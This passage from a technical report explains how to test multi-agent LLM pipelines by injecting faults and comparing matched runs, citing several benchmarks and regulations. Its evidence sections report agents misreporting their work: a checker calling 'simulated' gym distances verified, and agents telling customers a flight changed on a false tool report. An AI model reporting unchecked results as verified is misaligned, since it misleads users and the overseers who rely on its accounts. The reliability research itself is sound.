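| Faulty tool or interface | 7 | The parser returns an empty page and reports success |
| Defective brief | 4 | The contractor's request leaves out the type of cable |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | The supplier's price list is out of date |

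These shares are only a rough guide, because two systems account for 88 of the 95 runs and a language model, Claude, assigned the origins. The study did not measure how well Claude's labels agree with people's, though in the runs where people had labelled the decisive mistake, the origin Claude assigned was within one step of it 59% of the time.

The same study found that agents often had the information they needed to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how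 often agents use such evidence successfully.

Successful runs are a useful comparison, because an error that is common in failures may be just as common in successes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed debates among open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They also sampled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

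| Problem | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persisting with a wrong reading of the question | 8% | 60% |

A developer who looked only at failed runs might put a lot of effort into fixing reasoning errors, even though these were equally common in successful runs. The larger differences between failed and successful runs suggest testing whether a group can recover once most of its members are wrong. But these agents debated an answer rather than dividing up a task, so the shares may not apply to pipelines. The comparison also doesn't prove that early agreement caused the failures.

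### Running matched pairs

For each task, the developer runs the system once normally and once with the fault, keeping the model version and settings the same. If possible, the faulted run should reuse the saved outputs of the nodes before the fault, so that random variation in those nodes doesn't affect the comparison. The same normal run can be compared with every faulted run of that task. The cable system has five nodes, so testing three faults at each node on 100 tasks would take 1,500 faulted runs and 100 normal ones. A fitted method such as REPA could help the developer decide which faults to test first.

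Suppose a fault breaks 12 of 100 tasks that the clean runs got right, while 4 tasks that the clean runs got wrong now come out right. Accuracy has fallen by 8 points, but some answers would have changed anyway. An exact paired test uses only the 16 tasks whose results changed. If the fault made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like 16 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is

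p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 0.077.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 heads, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split the other way. By the usual threshold of 0.05, this result is not clear evidence that the fault is harmful, but it doesn't show that the fault is harmless either. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8 and p would be 0.007.

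The extra 100 tasks should be new. Running the same 100 twice gives less information, because a fault that breaks a task once is likely to break it again.

A second set of clean runs shows how much the results vary without a fault. If 16 of 100 answers also change between two clean runs, most of the changes in the example could be due to chance, even if the fault makes wrong answers more likely.

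Testing many faults also produces false findings. If 15 faults are all harmless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 54%. The developer can guard against this by retesting any apparently harmful fault on new tasks.

### Scoring the nodes and the final result

The matched runs provide most of the quantities a developer needs.

| Quantity | Calculation |
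|---|---|
| Damage from a fault at a node | (Tasks broken − tasks improved) / all tasks |
| Repair rate of a later node | Errors the node corrected / errors that reached it |
| Silent-failure rate | Wrong final results with no alarm / all wrong final results |
| Added cost | Extra tokens, time and money, compared with the clean runs |

In the example above, the damage is (12 − 4) / 100, or 8 points. The report should also give both accuracies so that readers can calculate matched retention. This damage is one measure of a node's influence, and it applies only to the fault the developer tested.

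To measure repair, the developer has to check whether each later node's output still contains the error. The developer should calculate each node's repair rate only over the errors that reached it, whereas Singh and Pawar divided each check's catches by all injected errors. The measurement should also separate corrections from deletions, because a node that removes a wrong price without finding the right one stops the error but leaves an omission.

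Repair rates can vary widely between tasks. Pitre and colleagues recorded whether the majority of agents was right at the start and end of a debate. Their figures imply that 34% of the groups that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer. The rate was 61% on medical questions but 11% on ethical ones. Of the groups that began with a correct majority, 9% ended up wrong, so a test should count the correct answers that later nodes make wrong as well as the errors they repair.

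The developer has to decide what counts as an alarm before measuring silent failures. A rejected message, a stopped run or a warning to a person might count, but a line in a log that nobody reads should not.

The clean runs are needed here too, because they show how often the alarm goes off when there is no fault. Suppose 1% of 10,000 quotes contain a fault, and an alarm catches 80% of those but also goes off for 5% of the quotes without one. That gives 80 true alarms and 495 false ones. People who find that about six out of seven alarms are false may stop checking them, and the faults would then go unnoticed.

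These measurements can be combined to rank the faults:

expected loss = frequency × damage × chance of going unnoticed.

The table applies this to the cable system, using invented figures. Expected loss is the number of wrong quotes per 10,000 that nobody notices.

| Fault | Frequency | Damage | Chance of going unnoticed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The converter omits the number of runs | 2% | 40 points | 90% | 72 |
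| The converter uses a wrong factor | 0.1% | 95 points | 80% | 7.6 |
| One analyst makes a multiplication mistake | 5% | 1 point | 90% | 4.5 |
| The writer sends an empty quote | 1% | 100 points | 2% | 2 |

The omission deserves attention first. The analyst's mistake is the most common fault, but the vote usually removes it. The empty quote does the most damage each time it occurs, but it ranks last because the contractor almost always notices it.

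The formula weights all wrong quotes equally and leaves out failures that someone notices. If quoting for half the cable costs the business far more than quoting slightly too high, the developer should multiply each row by the cost of the mistake. Failures that people notice also take time, which the developer can add separately.

A fault's frequency is usually the hardest part to estimate. The developer has to inspect a random sample of ordinary runs, because the developer chooses how often injected faults occur, and collections of failed runs leave out the successes. Rare faults need a large sample. If 300 runs contain no example of a fault, its frequency could still be as high as about 1%, since a fault with that frequency would be absent from 300 runs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049).

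### When an injection result is valid

Even a carefully matched test can support the wrong conclusion about why a system failed. In October 2026, He, Dong and colleagues studied this problem in *SSCBench*, using 1,191 faulted runs of single agents that handled airline bookings and online orders. The runs covered five models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

Several of the study's precautions also suit pipelines. The experimenters injected a fault only if the agent had first solved the same task without it. They confirmed that the fault took effect, which it did in all but two runs. They also made sure that the agent could discover the truth through its normal tools before it had to use the false information.

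This last precaution requires a definition of contradicting evidence. According to He and colleagues, the evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false information, concern the same item at the relevant time, and be unaltered by the fault. Together with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to refute the false information. A product catalogue that lists every available colour, for example, doesn't show which colour a customer ordered.

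In one test, a tool falsely reported that it had changed a flight reservation. The agent could discover the error by looking up the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In most of those 101 runs, the agent had not seen any contradicting evidence when it first used the report, so the count does not measure how often agents ignored such evidence.

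| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 17 |
| After first using it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The choice of repair depends on whether the agent saw the evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs and never looked up the reservation again, so an automatic lookup after each change might help it. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. An agent that sees the evidence and disregards it needs a different repair.

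The interface also made a large difference. When the experimenters removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation, the number that looked it up fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

Another fault injected in the study gives much stronger evidence of neglect. The experimenters moved the return flight's date to before the outbound flight and left both dates in the same record. The agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

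Timing also matters in the 68 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that contained evidence contradicting the error. In 32 of them, the evidence was already present when the fault entered. In the other 36, it arrived later, when an agent may already have acted on the error.

A final result can also hide an error that did harm earlier. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 no longer accepted the false report by the end. Someone reading only the end of the log would count these runs as recoveries, although each agent had already relied on the report. A test therefore needs to record when a node first uses the false content, whether the system later corrects itself, and whether it undoes the consequences.

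### What existing tools cover

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines three tests that developers often run separately. It repeats each task, rewords the request, and makes tools fail. It then checks the state of the system, such as whether a booking exists, instead of judging the agent's final message.

Repeating tasks matters because an average success rate can hide inconsistency. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

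Gupta tested single agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. With Gemini, rewording the request and adding distractions lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. When tools failed, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while an agent that also wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The benchmark had only 20 tasks, with two runs in each condition, so these differences could be partly due to chance. Both models are old by current standards.

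*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* introduces llmmas-otel, a logging tool that works on whole pipelines. The developer marks the points where agents exchange messages, use tools or call a model. The tool records what happens at those points and can inject a fault there, so logs from clean and faulted runs have the same layout.

| Where the fault occurs | Faults the tool can inject |
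|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Delay, loss, shortened text |
| Tool calls | Delay, timeout, missing tool, badly formed output |
| Model calls | Delay, timeout, network error, usage limit, badly formed output |

Most of these faults are easy for software to detect. The list does not include a plausible wrong number or a well-formed message that lacks one important fact, although shortening a message could sometimes produce such an omission. Developers can add other faults, and probably should, because incomplete but valid messages caused most of the silent failures in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

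Neither tool measures everything in the procedure above. ReliabilityBench provides repeated runs and a reliable check of the result, but only for single agents. llmmas-otel lets developers follow a fault from node to node, but they still have to decide whether each node's output is right.

### Repeating the test after a change

A new model, an edited prompt or a different retry rule can change how a system responds to a fault, so an old result may no longer apply. In systems that use a model to generate their workflow, such a change can also remove or merge steps. Repeating every fault test takes a lot of time and compute, and developers may hope to use an automatic score to judge whether the new workflow is close enough to the old one.

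In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested seven such scores. They made nine altered versions of each of 4,973 workflows by removing, merging or rewording 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. The work grew out of a Microsoft system that had been turning troubleshooting guides into workflows for more than two years.

No score detected every kind of change reliably. Scores that compare wording reacted strongly to harmless rewording. BERTScore, which compares meaning, was higher with half of the steps missing (0.72) than with 30% missing (0.68), because it compared only as many steps as the shorter workflow had. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave almost the same score in both cases.

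To detect missing steps, Kanda and colleagues recommend scoring how similar the two workflows are in structure and raising an alert when the score is below 0.75. This alert missed 41.6% of the workflows that had lost 30% of their steps. Harmless rewording also caused false alarms in up to 21.5% of cases, because the scoring can fail to match a reworded step to the original.

A workflow can lose its only check and still get a high structural score, as it can with the consistency score that Xu and colleagues used. If the check is the last of six steps in a row, the score without it is 0.91, well above the alert level. The score weights every step equally, whereas a fault injection test would show how much the missing check mattered.

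Kanda and colleagues never ran the workflows, so their results don't show which changes would cause a wrong answer. Half of the workflows also had six steps or fewer. A developer could still use these scores to spot large changes quickly, rerun the faults with the highest expected loss after every change, and run the full test before each major release.

### Finding the source of a failure from the logs

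Some failures will get past any test, and the developer then has to find their source in the logs. Automatic methods still do this poorly. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, studied runs that contain several related errors. Their method learns from human-annotated runs which types of error tend to lead to others. A language model then lists the errors it finds in a new log and rereads the log for errors that usually follow from those.

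The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the main comparison. The score for error types runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the model misses errors or reports false ones. For the last two columns, the model must identify both the type of error and its location correctly.

| Logs | Type, without EDGE | Type, with EDGE | Type and place, without EDGE | Type and place, with EDGE |
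|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant tasks | 33.5 | 42.1 | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Software repair | 26.7 | 39.0 | 1.4% | 2.0% |

EDGE helped the model recognise types of error, but the model could rarely locate the errors, especially in the long software logs. Hou and colleagues also tested EDGE on the same annotated runs it had learned from. When they kept some runs separate for testing, EDGE still raised the score for error types, by 8.4 points with one open model and 2.4 with another.

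Other methods have similar trouble with timing. The best one that He and colleagues tested found the exact step where an agent first relied on a false value in 51% of cases. Some published success rates may also be misleading, because the benchmark labels can be wrong. In 21 of the 25 Magentic-One runs where the surrounding program invented the final answer, the Who&When labels identify a different agent as the one at fault, though the orchestrator's blocked request had ended the run.

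When a developer deliberately injects a fault into a run, they know where the error started. They can use such runs to check whether a log-reading method correctly locates errors in their product before relying on it for real failures.

### Legal requirements and official guidance

Robustness is also a legal requirement for some products. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, and may use redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans.

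The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

A record of the faults tested, the damage they did and the repairs that followed could help a provider show that it had taken suitable measures under Article 15, although the article does not prescribe fault injection or set a minimum score. The record could also reveal redundancy that offers little protection, as with the cable system's three analysts when the converter is wrong.

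*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, addresses who can carry out such tests. It recommends that an organisation first work out how much control it has over the agents in a system, then choose controls that suit that situation, decide whether to deploy the system, and keep supervising it afterwards.

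The framework distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as in an internal pipeline for insurance claims. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules. In the third, agents interact on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

The full test described above is possible only when one organisation controls every node. On a shared platform, a developer can damage the messages that its own agents send and receive, but needs the other organisations' agreement to inject faults into their agents or read their logs. On the open internet, the developer may not know which agents are involved. It can still test how its own agents respond to false, incomplete or missing messages, but it can't measure how far an error spreads beyond them. Reid and colleagues list evaluating multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers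 and standards bodies still need to fill.
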